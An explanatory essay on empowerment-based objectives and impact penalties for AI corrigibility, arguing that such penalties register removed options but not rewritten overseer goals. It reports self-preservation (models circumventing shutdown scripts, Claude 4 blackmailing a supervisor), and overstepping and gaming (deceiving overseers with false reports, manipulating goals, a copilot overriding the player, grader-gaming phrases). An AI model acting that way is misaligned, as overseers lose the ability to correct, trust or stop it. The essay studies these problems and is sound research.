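# Why penalties for lost human empowerment do not register changes to a person's goals

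## Empowerment, option sets and penalties: the concepts needed

An AI system can stop the person in charge of it from shutting it down by disabling the off button, or by influencing the person until they no longer want to press it. Some AI safety researchers hope to protect people by using empowerment, a measure of how much a person's actions can bring about in the world. A system could be rewarded for raising a person's empowerment or penalized for lowering it. A system penalized for every loss has a reason to leave the button working, but it is much less obvious that it has a reason to leave the person's wishes alone.

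Both routes appear in an early paper, *Corrigibility* (2015), in which Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked how to build a system that tolerates, and preferably helps, its programmers' attempts to correct it. A simple program shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button. But they argued that a system with enough autonomy and general intelligence could consider disabling the shutdown code, physically blocking the button, building new agents that have no button, or "psychologically manipulating the programmers into not pressing the button". They wrote separate requirements for the two routes. The system must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and it must preserve their ability to correct it or shut it down.

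Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, states the problem without a literal button, as the task of designing an agent that shuts down on request, does not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad doubts that existing arguments and experiments show this to be hard in the cases that matter most, where the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. In the experiment he examines most closely, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models got around the shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. A plain instruction to comply reduced the rate to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later found that telling three leading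 models how to shut themselves down eliminated the behavior. These results concern interference with a script, and the experiment did not test whether models would try to change the mind of the person who ordered the shutdown.

### States, actions, policies and goals

An overseer is the person whose job is to correct, redirect or stop an AI system. Suppose the overseer has a console with four buttons: continue, revise, pause and shut down. Each button leads to a different outcome.

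A *state* is the condition of the world at one moment, such as the system running with its job half done. An *action* is something the overseer can do in that state, here pressing one button. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, such as "press continue unless the test report shows that someone is getting hurt". A policy can involve chance, so a person in the same state might press "continue" most of the time and "revise" occasionally.

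A *goal* is what the overseer wants the world to be like. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) represents a goal as the set of states in which the person would count it as attained. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) combines the four notions in one model. A human and a robot choose actions at the same time, and the next state depends on both choices and possibly on chance. The human's policy depends on her goal, which the robot cannot observe.

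### How much can a press of a button carry?

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv looked for a measure of how good a situation is for an agent that would work for any creature or robot, without a designer tuning it to each task. Their examples were sugar around a bacterium, social status in a group of chimpanzees and money in a bank account. They thought that having more of any of these gives an agent more options. Counting the available actions is a poor way to measure options, because several actions can have the same result and one action can have several results. So they turned to information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines.

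That theory has a sender, a receiver and a channel between them. The sender transmits a signal, and the channel determines how likely each received signal is, given the transmitted one. *Mutual information* is how much an observer learns, on average, about the transmitted signal from the received one. Suppose the overseer is the sender, the outcome is the received signal, and she presses each of the four buttons a quarter of the time. Someone who cannot see her hand needs two yes-or-no questions to find out which button she pressed, so their uncertainty is 2 bits. Seeing the outcome removes all of that uncertainty, so the outcome carries 2 bits about the press.

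Mutual information depends on how often the sender chooses each input as well as on the channel. If an overseer always presses continue, the mutual information is zero even though all four buttons work, because an observer learns nothing from her choice. If she presses continue 97 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent of the time, it is about 0.24 bits.

*Channel capacity* removes the habits. It is the highest mutual information that any pattern of sending could achieve over the same channel. Klyubin and his co-authors defined empowerment as the capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions to what the agent later senses. With later states of the world in place of sensor readings, the definition reads

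$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s),\qquad I(A;S'\mid s)=\sum_{a,\,s'}p(a)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,\log_2\frac{p(s'\mid s,a)}{p(s'\mid s)}.$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $A$ the action and $S'$ the later state. The fraction compares an outcome's probability after one action with its average probability across all actions, weighted by $p(a)$, the probability of choosing each action. The maximum is taken over every possible $p(a)$. For the console, this maximum is 2 bits, even if the overseer only ever chooses continue.

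By design, empowerment "quantifies what the agent can potentially do, not what it actually does", in the words of Klyubin and colleagues. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment* that the maximization assumes a controller that is free to act and not bound by an existing strategy. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the maximizing pattern of choices as a device for scoring a state, not a prediction of the human's behavior.

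Where every action has exactly one outcome, the formula shrinks to a count. Salge and colleagues give the steps. Knowing the action leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, so the mutual information equals the uncertainty about the outcome alone. That uncertainty is greatest when all the reachable outcomes are equally likely, and its value is then the logarithm of their number:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s)=\log_2(\text{number of distinct reachable outcomes}).$$

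The distinct outcomes that a person can reach make up their option set. The console has four of them, and $\log_2 4=2$.

### Duplicate buttons, faulty buttons and longer horizons

Suppose a wiring fault makes the pause button do exactly what continue does. The overseer still has four buttons but only three outcomes, and her empowerment falls to $\log_2 3$, about 1.58 bits. To reach that figure, she would have to make the three outcomes equally likely by pressing each of the two identical buttons a sixth of the time and each of the other two a third of the time. Pressing all four equally often would yield only 1.5 bits, because the duplicated outcome would occur half the time. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv point out in a companion paper, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, that an agent with a hundred actions that all produce the same perceived result has no control over the world at all.

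Noise lowers capacity more gradually. If each button works nine times out of ten and otherwise triggers one of the other three outcomes at random, capacity drops from 2 bits to about 1.37. If only the pause button is faulty, and half the presses on it let the system continue, capacity is about 1.70 bits, which is between the values for a dead pause button and a working one. The best pattern of presses is then uneven, with only about 15 percent going to pause. For cases like this, Salge and colleagues use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts from an initial pattern, such as equal frequencies, and repeatedly shifts weight toward the actions whose outcomes differ most from the average.

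Empowerment can also be measured over a sequence of actions instead of a single press, by treating the whole sequence as the signal and looking at the state after the last action. In the companion paper, an agent on an open grid can step in four directions or stay put. It can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, so its five-step empowerment is $\log_2 61$, or about 5.93 bits. Adding a box that the agent can push raises this to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent can end in the same cell with the box in different positions. The box adds nothing to empowerment if the agent cannot perceive it.

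That last result comes from measuring at the agent's own sensors, as the original definition does. Later papers measure empowerment differently. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), which trains assistants to raise a person's empowerment, uses the states that the person's actions lead to. In one of its illustrations, a robot operates four doors for a person. One door is too small to use and another leads to a place the person can already reach through a third, so opening all four lets the person reach no more places than opening the right two. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole trajectories of states and let the person react to what happens along the way. These versions can give different values over many steps or when part of the world is out of sight. For one press at a console whose outcomes the overseer can see, they all give 2 bits.

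These calculations are *goal-agnostic*, meaning that one can do them without knowing or estimating the person's goal. For Klyubin and colleagues, the main advantage of using information theory was that the measure does not depend on the task or on the meaning of the actions and states.

### Penalties and baselines

Designers usually give an AI system an objective, a score that it acts to increase. An *impact penalty* is an amount they subtract from that score when the system changes the world in ways the task did not call for. Heitzig and Potham describe the general idea as keeping agents conservative by penalizing deviation from a *baseline*, the situation against which one measures the change. An *empowerment penalty* applies to a single quantity, the overseer's empowerment, and lowers the score when that quantity falls below its baseline. If the baseline is 2 bits and she now has 1.58,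 the shortfall is 0.42 bits.

The penalty depends on the baseline used to measure the loss. Suppose the pause button wears out while the system is at work. If the baseline is the starting state, the system is penalized for the 0.42-bit loss even though it didn't cause the failure, so it has a reason to repair the button. If the baseline is what would have happened had the system done nothing, the button would have failed anyway, so the system incurs no penalty and has no reason to repair it.

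### Cutting the wire, faking the report, changing the aim

Suppose a test report shows the overseer that the system is harming customers. She wants them safe, so she is about to press shut down. The system can prevent this by *removing an option*. It cuts the wire behind the button, so when she presses it, the system keeps running. Her goal and her picture of the situation haven't changed, but one of her four outcomes is no longer available.

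In *deception*, the system leaves the wire intact but replaces the report with a false one in which no customer comes to harm. Pressing shut down would still work, and she would still do it to protect the customers if she knew the truth. She presses continue because she believes they are safe.

In *goal rewriting*, the report is accurate and the button works, but over weeks of conversation the system has led her to care about finishing the project and to stop caring about the customers. She understands the report and knows that she could end the harm with one press, but she presses "continue".

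In both of the last two cases the overseer "does not want to press the button", so the phrase doesn't distinguish them. Whether she wants to press it depends on her goal and on what she believes the button will do, and deception changes her beliefs while goal rewriting changes her goal. A practical test is to ask what would make her press the button again. Repairing the wire would restore the removed option, and showing her the real report would correct the deception, but neither would make any difference if her goal had been rewritten.

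Formal models do not always represent these distinctions. Soares and colleagues represent a manipulative action by its effect on the probability that the programmers press the shutdown button, and they give deceiving the programmers and physically stopping them as two examples. This description does not distinguish the faked report from the changed aim, since each makes the overseer less likely to press the button. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that everyone observes the state fully, which rules out false beliefs about it. They also hold the goal fixed within each window of interaction.

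Some cases also fall between the categories. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, describes a person who asks an assistant for driving directions, finds them reliable, stops checking them, and a year later cannot reconstruct the route alone. The person has grown used to not overruling the assistant, although nobody lied, the destination never changed and all the roads are open. Oberman models this as a loss of power with "goals intact and hands tied" and leaves the separate case of "hands free and aim moved" to future work. On this account, a relationship with an advisor can change both how much of the advice a person follows and what the person wants.

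Real manipulation often mixes the types. In a single week, an overseer might receive a report that omits a bad result, hear steady praise for having the nerve to keep going, and find that the shutdown button now sits behind two confirmation screens. *Human Control* (2023) names threats, deception and withheld information as the main worry in the shutdown setting, but it also considers influence on a person's mood and preferences, and describes a hypothetical agent that cures cancer while manipulating the human into giving it more computing power. Threats are hard to classify. Thorstad recounts an experiment in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and threatened to reveal the affair unless he called off the shutdown. The supervisor's beliefs about the threat were accurate and his goals were his own. He could still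 order the shutdown, but he could no longer count on keeping his secret if he did.

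## Assistants trained to increase a person's empowerment

An assistant can try to work out what a person wants by watching them, which is the approach taken in research on *assistance games*. In these games, a person and a machine share one objective, but only the person knows what it is. The machine keeps a probability for each goal the person might have and updates it after each of the person's actions. This works well if the real goal is among the candidates and the person acts roughly as the machine predicts. Otherwise the machine can settle on the wrong goal, and its help can then keep the person from reaching the real one.

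Du and colleagues proposed rewarding the assistant for raising the person's empowerment, so that it doesn't have to guess their goal. For example, a robot that clears heavy objects out of a hallway helps the person standing there, whichever room they are heading for. If the robot carried the person instead, it would be doing the walking for them, and it would have to know which room they wanted to reach.

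Five years later, in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) gave a further reason, the risk of manipulation. Developers often train language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. Ellis and colleagues warn that people's values may change over time and that training a model to score well on such judgments can lead to power seeking and manipulation. They offer empowerment as an alternative that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Their experiments did not address whether it avoids manipulation.

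### Counting where a person could end up

Du and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns to prefer those that lead to more reward over time. Their method, AvE, has a reward with two parts:

$$R(s_a,s_h)=R_{\text{original}}(s_a,s_h)+c_{\text{emp}}\cdot\mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h).$$

Here $s_a$ is the assistant's state and $s_h$ is the person's. The first part covers whatever the designer wants regardless of the person's goal, such as not bumping into things. The second part is the person's empowerment multiplied by a weight the designer chooses, $c_{\text{emp}}$. With a weight of zero, the assistant ignores the person's options, and a very large weight makes the first part negligible.

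To calculate the second part in a small grid world, the program samples 1,000 sequences of moves from the current state. It records where everything ends up, counts the distinct results and takes the logarithm of that count.

Counting final states doesn't work when positions are continuous, because nearly every simulated sequence ends somewhere slightly different. Du and colleagues therefore used a proxy that is easier to compute. They simulated a few sequences, wrote each final state as a list of numbers and measured the variance, or how widely the numbers spread around their average. On a simulated pendulum, the proxy peaked at the upright position, as true empowerment does. The proxy assumes that noise is small and about the same everywhere.

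Variance can be higher for a person who has fewer options. Suppose one person can stop at any of the eleven meter marks along a ten-meter corridor, while another can stop only at the two ends. The first has about 3.46 bits of empowerment and the second has 1 bit. But the variance of the final positions is 10 for the first person and 25 for the second, so the proxy wrongly ranks the second person as more empowered.

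### Blocks on a grid

Du and colleagues first compared empowerment with goal inference in a simulation. A simulated human tries to reach a goal cell by always moving greedily towards it, but blocks too heavy for the human to move stand in the way. The assistant can push a block into any adjacent open cell. It sees the human and the blocks but not the goal. In one scenario, two blocks trap the human in a corner, and in the other, four blocks surround the human in the center. Each scenario had 100 trials with random goals, and a trial failed if the human had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

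| Assistant | Corner: success (mean steps) | Center: success (mean steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal, with every cell as a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Raises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
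| Raises the variance proxy | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |

Goal inference worked better than empowerment when the list of candidate goals was short and correct. In the center, it got the human to the goal in 2.57 steps, compared with 4.8 for empowerment. With a wrong or very long list, it failed about half the time. The average of 2.27 steps in the fourth row is low only because it excludes the failed trials.

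The failures all occurred when an assistant that was mistaken or unsure about the goal pushed a block on top of it. The human then waited in the next cell, which gave the assistant no further evidence about where the goal was, and nothing changed until time ran out. An assistant that raises empowerment would move that block, because a human standing beside a block has fewer places to go. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods for this reason. However, some of the gap comes from how simple the simulated human is, since a real person would probably wave or complain.

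### Landing with a copilot

The second test had people play the computer game Lunar Lander. The player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft at a randomly chosen site marked by two flags, which most people find very hard. Du and colleagues added a copilot that could change the player's thruster inputs. The copilot earned reward for landing at the right site, but it couldn't see where the site was and could infer this only from the player's last 20 inputs. One version also received an empowerment bonus, based on the variance of the craft's final position over ten simulated trajectories and given a weight of 0.001.

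The first tests of the copilots used simulated pilots. A pilot that chose a wrong action 30 percent of the time landed successfully in 11.6 percent of games when flying alone, 8.5 percent with the ordinary copilot and 30.7 percent with the empowerment copilot. For a pilot that tended to repeat its last action, the empowerment bonus made almost no difference (37.3 against 38.4 percent).

Then 20 people, aged 21 to 49, each played 25 practice games followed by 50 games with each copilot. They did not know how the copilots differed, and the order of the copilots varied. They landed successfully 17 percent of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33 percent with the empowerment copilot. The empowerment copilot slowed and steadied the craft but reduced the player's control over the side thrusters.

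On a seven-point scale, players agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55). They also rated it higher for leaving them sufficient control (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions. The study is therefore good evidence that the bonus helped people land, but weaker evidence that it made them feel in control. Because both copilots earned reward for landing, the study tested a small empowerment bonus added to a task reward, not empowerment as an assistant's only aim.

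### Learning from what people actually do

Simulating possible futures gets harder as the world gets more complicated. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaces the simulations with *effective empowerment*, a measure that a neural network can learn from recorded behavior. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between the person's current action and the state of the world some time later, given how the person and the assistant actually behave. It is not maximized over other ways the person might have acted.

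*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a hiker on a mountain to distinguish potential empowerment, its term for empowerment in the original sense, from effective empowerment. At the peak, the hiker's potential empowerment is high because she could take any of several trails down. Her effective empowerment is high only if she actually takes different trails on different occasions. Because effective empowerment depends on her habits, a change in what she wants can raise or lower it.

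To estimate it, Myers and colleagues use *contrastive learning*, which trains networks on a matching task. The program takes many recorded moments of play, together with a state that followed each moment some steps later, and shuffles the later states. The networks have to match each moment with its own later state. In one version of the task they receive the current state, the assistant's action and the person's action. In the other they don't receive the person's action. If knowing the person's action makes the matching easier, then the action carried information about the future, and the assistant gets a reward in proportion:

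$$r=\big(\phi(s,a^{R},a^{H})-\phi'(s,a^{R})\big)^{\top}\psi(s^{+})\;\approx\;\log\frac{P(s^{+}\mid s,a^{R},a^{H})}{P(s^{+}\mid s,a^{R})}+\text{constant}.$$

The symbols $\phi$, $\phi'$ and $\psi$ are lists of numbers that the networks produce, $a^R$ and $a^H$ are the actions of the assistant (the robot) and the human, and $s^+$ is the later state. Suppose a person at a junction is equally likely to turn left or right, and each turn leads to a different room. The room they reach is twice as likely once we know which way they turned, so the fraction is 2 and its logarithm, $\log_2 2$, is 1 bit. If a block diverts both paths into the same room, knowing the turn makes no difference, so the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. An assistant trained on this reward would learn to move the block.

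They tested the method on harder versions of the block grid, with up to ten blocks, and on Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. With two blocks, the method eventually did about as well as AvE but learned more slowly. On the harder grids, AvE did worse than an assistant that acted at random, and the new method did much better than both.

In Overcooked, the human was a program trained to imitate how people play, and the assistant moved ingredients and dishes around. In a cramped kitchen, the team scored 91.3 with the new method, 69.3 with a random assistant, 39.2 with an assistant that inferred the human's reward and 5.1 with AvE. The new method also scored highest in the other two kitchens, but beat the random assistant by less (72.0 against 59.4, and 8.4 against 6.0). The random assistant came second in two of the three kitchens, so the other methods were not strong competition.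 In one game, the assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full and finishing it looked quicker. No real people took part in any of these tests.

### Does more influence mean getting more of what you want?

Myers and colleagues also proved that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees the person a certain amount of reward, on average across all the reward functions the person might have. The theorem assumes that the person tends to choose better actions but sometimes errs, and that the person can eventually reach every state. It also assumes that the possible reward functions are spread uniformly, so that no state is more likely than another to be the one the person values.

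A uniform spread is a strong assumption, since people care much more about some outcomes than others. Ji and colleagues proved a similar result for a single agent that must adapt to an unknown task. They also showed that without a uniform spread, a highly empowered state may not help the agent at all with its actual task.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues similarly conclude that an assistant that maximizes a person's empowerment can prefer to give them broad influence over things that serve none of their goals. Suppose a designer can give the overseer either the four-button console or a panel that sets the machine's casing to any of 1,024 colors and does nothing else. The panel is worth 10 bits and the console 2, so the assistant would choose the panel, even though the overseer could no longer stop anything. In simulations of random environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared empowerment with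 two measures that do depend on goals. The scores were correlated, but empowerment and the goal-based measures ranked the same state highest only about half the time.

### Finishing only the obvious code

Ellis and colleagues, several of whom worked on the 2024 project, applied the idea to language models. They trained assistants that suggest code while a programmer types, as GitHub Copilot does. Such assistants often start well but keep writing past the point where the programmer has a decision to make. The programmer accepts a large block of code and then has to go back and fix the part based on a wrong guess.

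They start from the observation that predictable typing carries little information. If a programmer has begun a loop over a list, the rest of the line is nearly certain, but what the loop should do is not. The assistant should finish the line and stop there. In training, the program takes a piece of finished code, cuts it at a random point and asks a language model how likely each possible continuation was, given only the code so far. It then trains the assistant on the longest continuation whose total probability is above a threshold:

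$$i^{*}=\max\{\,i : -\log_2\hat\pi(\text{next } i \text{ tokens}\mid\text{code so far})<\eta\,\}.$$

Tokens are the short chunks of text that language models read and write, and $\hat\pi$ is the language model's estimate of their probability. Most of the tests use $\eta=0.32$, which requires the whole continuation to have a probability of at least about 80 percent.

Uncertainty about a person's next token limits its effective empowerment, because the token cannot carry more information about the later text than that uncertainty. Predictable text therefore has low effective empowerment, and the person loses little by leaving it to the assistant. But text that is hard to predict does not always have high effective empowerment. A variable's name, for example, may be hard to predict and still make no difference to what the program does. Ellis and colleagues call their estimate rough but say it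 works well for choosing where to stop.

The training set had 4,138 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. Although the method is meant to learn from text that people wrote, a language model, Gemma-3-27B-it, wrote the solutions. The same model acted as the programmer in the main simulation. For 554 new problems, it received the problem statement, accepted or rejected each of the assistant's suggestions and then added some code. The table shows how often the finished program passed every test.

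| Assistant model | Trained on empowerment | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |

The empowerment assistants again came first when the programmer was a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but Qwen3-8B's lead was small (21.8 against 19.8 percent, with a standard error of 1.9 points on each). The paper's abstract reports an average gain of 192 percent over a baseline that was also trained on continuations, which is more than its tables support. With Gemma as the programmer, the gains over the baseline trained on 20-token continuations are 151 percent for the Llama assistant, 107 percent for Qwen3-8B and 93 percent for Qwen3-14B.

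Eighteen people then tried two versions of the Llama assistant, each person working on one of two Python problems. They worked alone for 25 minutes and then spent 15 minutes with each assistant, without knowing which was which. One assistant had the empowerment training, with a looser threshold of $\eta=4$. The other had no special training and was limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Fourteen of the 18 said they would rather use the empowerment assistant. Participants accepted 8.08 percent of its suggestions, against 6.18 percent of the other's, and later deleted fewer of the characters they had accepted from it.

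The empowerment assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, and they were about half as long. People may simply have liked getting fewer, shorter suggestions, and the study can't separate that from the benefit of stopping at the right place. The simulations are slight evidence that the stopping place matters, because an untrained assistant limited to 10 tokens led to fewer correct programs than the empowerment assistant did.

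### When the person wants to land

Du and colleagues found that when they set the weight on empowerment too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A craft can go to many places from the air but not from the ground, so the copilot prevented the player from landing, which was the player's goal.

The same conflict arises whenever someone gives up options on purpose. Myers and colleagues call this perhaps the main risk of their approach. They write that a family that has a child will have fewer choices about where to go on vacation, but nobody wants an assistant that stops families from having children. At the four-button console, pressing "shut down" might leave the overseer with only one possible outcome from then on, which means an empowerment of 0 bits. An assistant rewarded for her future empowerment would have a reason to keep her from pressing it.

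The copilot worked well with a weight of 0.001, so tuning may be enough to prevent hovering. Du and colleagues found that weight by trying values from 0.00001 to 10 and counting successful landings. They could do this because they knew that the players wanted to land. A designer who doesn't know what people want can't tune the weight this way.

A better reply is that the copilot looked only a short way ahead. A real craft runs out of fuel, and a pilot who has landed safely can do far more over the following years than one who has crashed, so landing is the empowering choice over a long enough horizon. This seems right about landing, but the horizon also needs tuning. An assistant that looks decades ahead would oppose spending money on a nice dinner, because saving it would give the person more options later. And some commitments, like the family's, may never restore the options they remove.

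Effective empowerment may not avoid the problem, even though it counts what a person tends to do rather than everything they could do. Myers and colleagues say that it helps people reach the states they want rather than all states, but they also gave the example of the family as a warning about their own method. Du and colleagues suggest a hybrid that uses empowerment during uncertain periods and goal inference the rest of the time. This would let people commit, but the assistant would still need goal inference to recognize when a person has committed and to what. The coding assistant avoids the difficulty more simply, because it can only make suggestions, which a programmer who has decided on a design can ignore.

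Myers and colleagues also point out that someone has to choose whose empowerment to raise. The choice matters because helping one person can disempower others, the problem that *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) is named for. Reversing the sign of the training objective would make the assistant reduce a person's empowerment instead, and Myers and colleagues imagine someone using the method this way against political opponents.

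### The goals in these experiments never moved

All of these objections take the person's goal as given. So did the experiments.

| Experiment | Who the person was | Where the goal came from | What the assistant could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block grid (2020) | A program that moves greedily | A cell chosen at random | Move blocks |
| Lunar Lander (2020) | Simulated pilots, then 20 players | The landing site in the game | Change thruster inputs |
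| Block grid (2024) | A simulated human | A cell the researchers set | Move blocks |
| Overcooked (2024) | A program that imitates players | The rules of the game | Move ingredients and dishes |
| Coding simulation (2025) | A language model | A problem statement with tests | Suggest code |
| Coding study (2025) | 18 people | A problem statement with tests | Suggest code |

In the block grids, the simulated human has a goal cell, and nothing the assistant does with the blocks can change it. A method with a strong tendency to rewrite people's goals would still have received a perfect score on these tests. The same is true of Overcooked, where the imitation program has no wants that the assistant's actions could alter. A Lunar Lander player could in principle lose interest in the flags and come to enjoy hovering, but the game would still have counted that as a failure to land.

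Suggesting code comes closest to an action that could change someone's mind, because a person reads the suggestion and may adopt its approach. Ellis and colleagues wanted to avoid a related problem, rewarding an assistant for persuading programmers to accept flawed code. In the simulations, they therefore also used a score that counts only correct programs and subtracts for the text the programmer had to read and write. This works because tests determine whether a program is correct, regardless of what the programmer has come to think. A goal that exists only in the programmer's head, such as how a game should feel to play, would have no fixed test to check against.

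The theorem of Myers and colleagues has the same limit. They draw the person's reward function from a distribution that the assistant cannot influence, so the assistant can affect how much reward the person gets but cannot change the function.

When an assistant talks with people about their lives, much of what it says could affect what they want. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines such assistants and the *preference models* used to train them, which learn to score answers as people would. It reports a test of preference models on 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers. The paper argues that if people's ratings mostly reflect how satisfied they are in the moment, ordinary training may not reliably reduce disempowerment, and developers should build preference models that use empowerment as a training signal.

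Training an assistant to increase a person's empowerment in conversation would first require a way to score empowerment. *Who's in Charge?* used an automated grader to classify answers, and the grader sometimes treated identical advice differently only because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant trained with a grader like that could learn to add the phrase without changing its advice.

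## Turning the measure into a penalty for lost empowerment

A system rewarded for a person's empowerment has an incentive to oppose anything the person does that uses up options, which is why the Lunar Lander copilot hovered. With an empowerment penalty, the system earns reward only from the task. It loses reward if it takes options away from the person but gains none by adding them.

The form of the penalty comes from research on *side effects*, the damage a system does on the way to its goal because nobody told it to avoid that damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of an agent that takes the shortest path and breaks a vase standing in the way. They subtract from the task reward a weighted measure of how far the world has moved from a baseline state. If the measure is the overseer's lost empowerment,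 the system's score at each step is

$$r_t-\beta\cdot\max\big(0,\ \mathfrak{E}_H(s'_t)-\mathfrak{E}_H(s_t)\big).$$

Here $r_t$ is the task reward, $s_t$ is the actual state, $s'_t$ is the baseline state and $\mathfrak{E}_H$ is the overseer's empowerment. The maximum makes the penalty zero whenever the overseer has at least as much empowerment in the actual state as in the baseline state. The designer chooses the weight $\beta$.

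Suppose the system earns one point for every hour its project runs, and the overseer pauses it a quarter of the time. Cutting the wire behind the pause button would gain the system 0.25 points per hour, but it would also lower her empowerment from 2 bits to 1.58. With a weight of 0.5, the penalty for this loss is 0.21 points per hour, so the system still gains by cutting the wire. With a weight of 1, the penalty is 0.42 points per hour, which is more than the gain.

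A system will therefore accept the penalty if its task is valuable enough. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a strict rule because some tasks require irreversible changes. A rule that the starting state must always remain reachable would stop a robot from ever making an omelette, because it can't unbreak the eggs. To set the penalty's weight, they tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that led to the best behavior by a standard the agent couldn't see. Choosing the weight this way requires a designer who already knows what good behavior looks like.

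### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, but it penalizes the system even when a pause button wears out by itself. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that this baseline can even penalize the system for the movement of a clock's hands. In one test by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry person. With two of the three penalties they tried, an agent with this baseline took the dish off the belt, because many earlier states become unreachable once someone has eaten the sushi.

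The second baseline, *inaction from the start*, is the state the world would be in now if the system had never acted. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent leaves it alone. In another test, a vase is about to fall off the belt, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so several versions of the penalty count the intact vase as a deviation at every later step. Under those versions, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call *offsetting*. An empowerment penalty could have the same effect. If the overseer asks the system to remove the revise button and rewards it on completion, the penalty for her lost 0.42 bits continues after the reward, so the system has a reason to reinstall the button.

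The third baseline, *inaction from the last step*, is what would have happened if the system had done nothing at only its most recent step. The system is then penalized once for each change, with no remaining penalty to offset. To catch delayed effects, the designer has to simulate the results of both acting and doing nothing, because a vase dropped from a tall building is still whole a moment later.

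In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues favored this last baseline. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, described a case where it fails. An agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The forward simulation penalizes the agent for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. From then on, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty and the agent walks away. If the baseline is instead inaction from the start, the vase stays intact in it, so the agent has a reason to close the door. They therefore recommended inaction from the start.

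The table applies the three baselines to the pause button. In the last row, the system has to open the console's cabinet to install an update, and damp air will ruin the button unless the system closes the cabinet again.

| What happens | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Inaction from the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The button wears out by itself | 0.42 bits at every later step | 0 | 0 |
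| The system cuts the wire | 0.42 bits at every later step | 0.42 bits at every later step | 0.42 bits once |
| The system leaves the cabinet open | 0.42 bits at every step after the button fails | 0.42 bits at every step after the button fails | Slightly under 0.42 bits once, on opening the cabinet, even if the system then closes it |

Both inaction baselines also depend on what counts as doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that a self-driving car on a winding road will crash if it does nothing, so it receives no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats when the baseline is inaction from the last step. Similarly, a system that keeps the overseer's console powered could disable her buttons without penalty, because the whole console would have gone dead without its help.

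### Why a penalty rather than a bonus?

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues defined an exact test for whether an extra term in the objective gives a system a reason to interfere. The test removes the task reward, leaving only the extra term. The system has a reason to interfere if some course of action then scores higher than a default such as doing nothing.

Suppose the overseer never uses the revise button and is about to remove it herself. A system that earns a bonus for her empowerment scores 2 bits if it stops her and 1.58 if it doesn't, so it has a reason to stop her. Now suppose the system is instead penalized for any loss of her empowerment relative to what she would have had if it had been inactive from the start. It incurs no penalty either way, because she would have removed the button anyway. Since no action can score better than doing nothing, the system has no reason to interfere.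 This result depends on the baseline as well as on replacing the bonus with a penalty. If the penalty is measured against the starting state, removing the button counts as a loss of 0.42 bits, and the system again has a reason to stop her.

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a reward for an agent's ability to complete possible future tasks. Their smallest example has two states. If the agent does nothing, the world moves irreversibly from the first state to the second. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the agent does better by keeping the world in the first state, unless the second is at least a hundred times as likely to be the goal of a future task. In the sushi test, an agent with this reward took the dish in every episode. It never took the dish when they added a baseline, so that the reward counted only what the agent could also have achieved after doing nothing.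 When a neural network estimated the reward, the agent interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. They proved that the baseline removes the incentive to interfere, but only in deterministic worlds.

### A vase in place of the sushi

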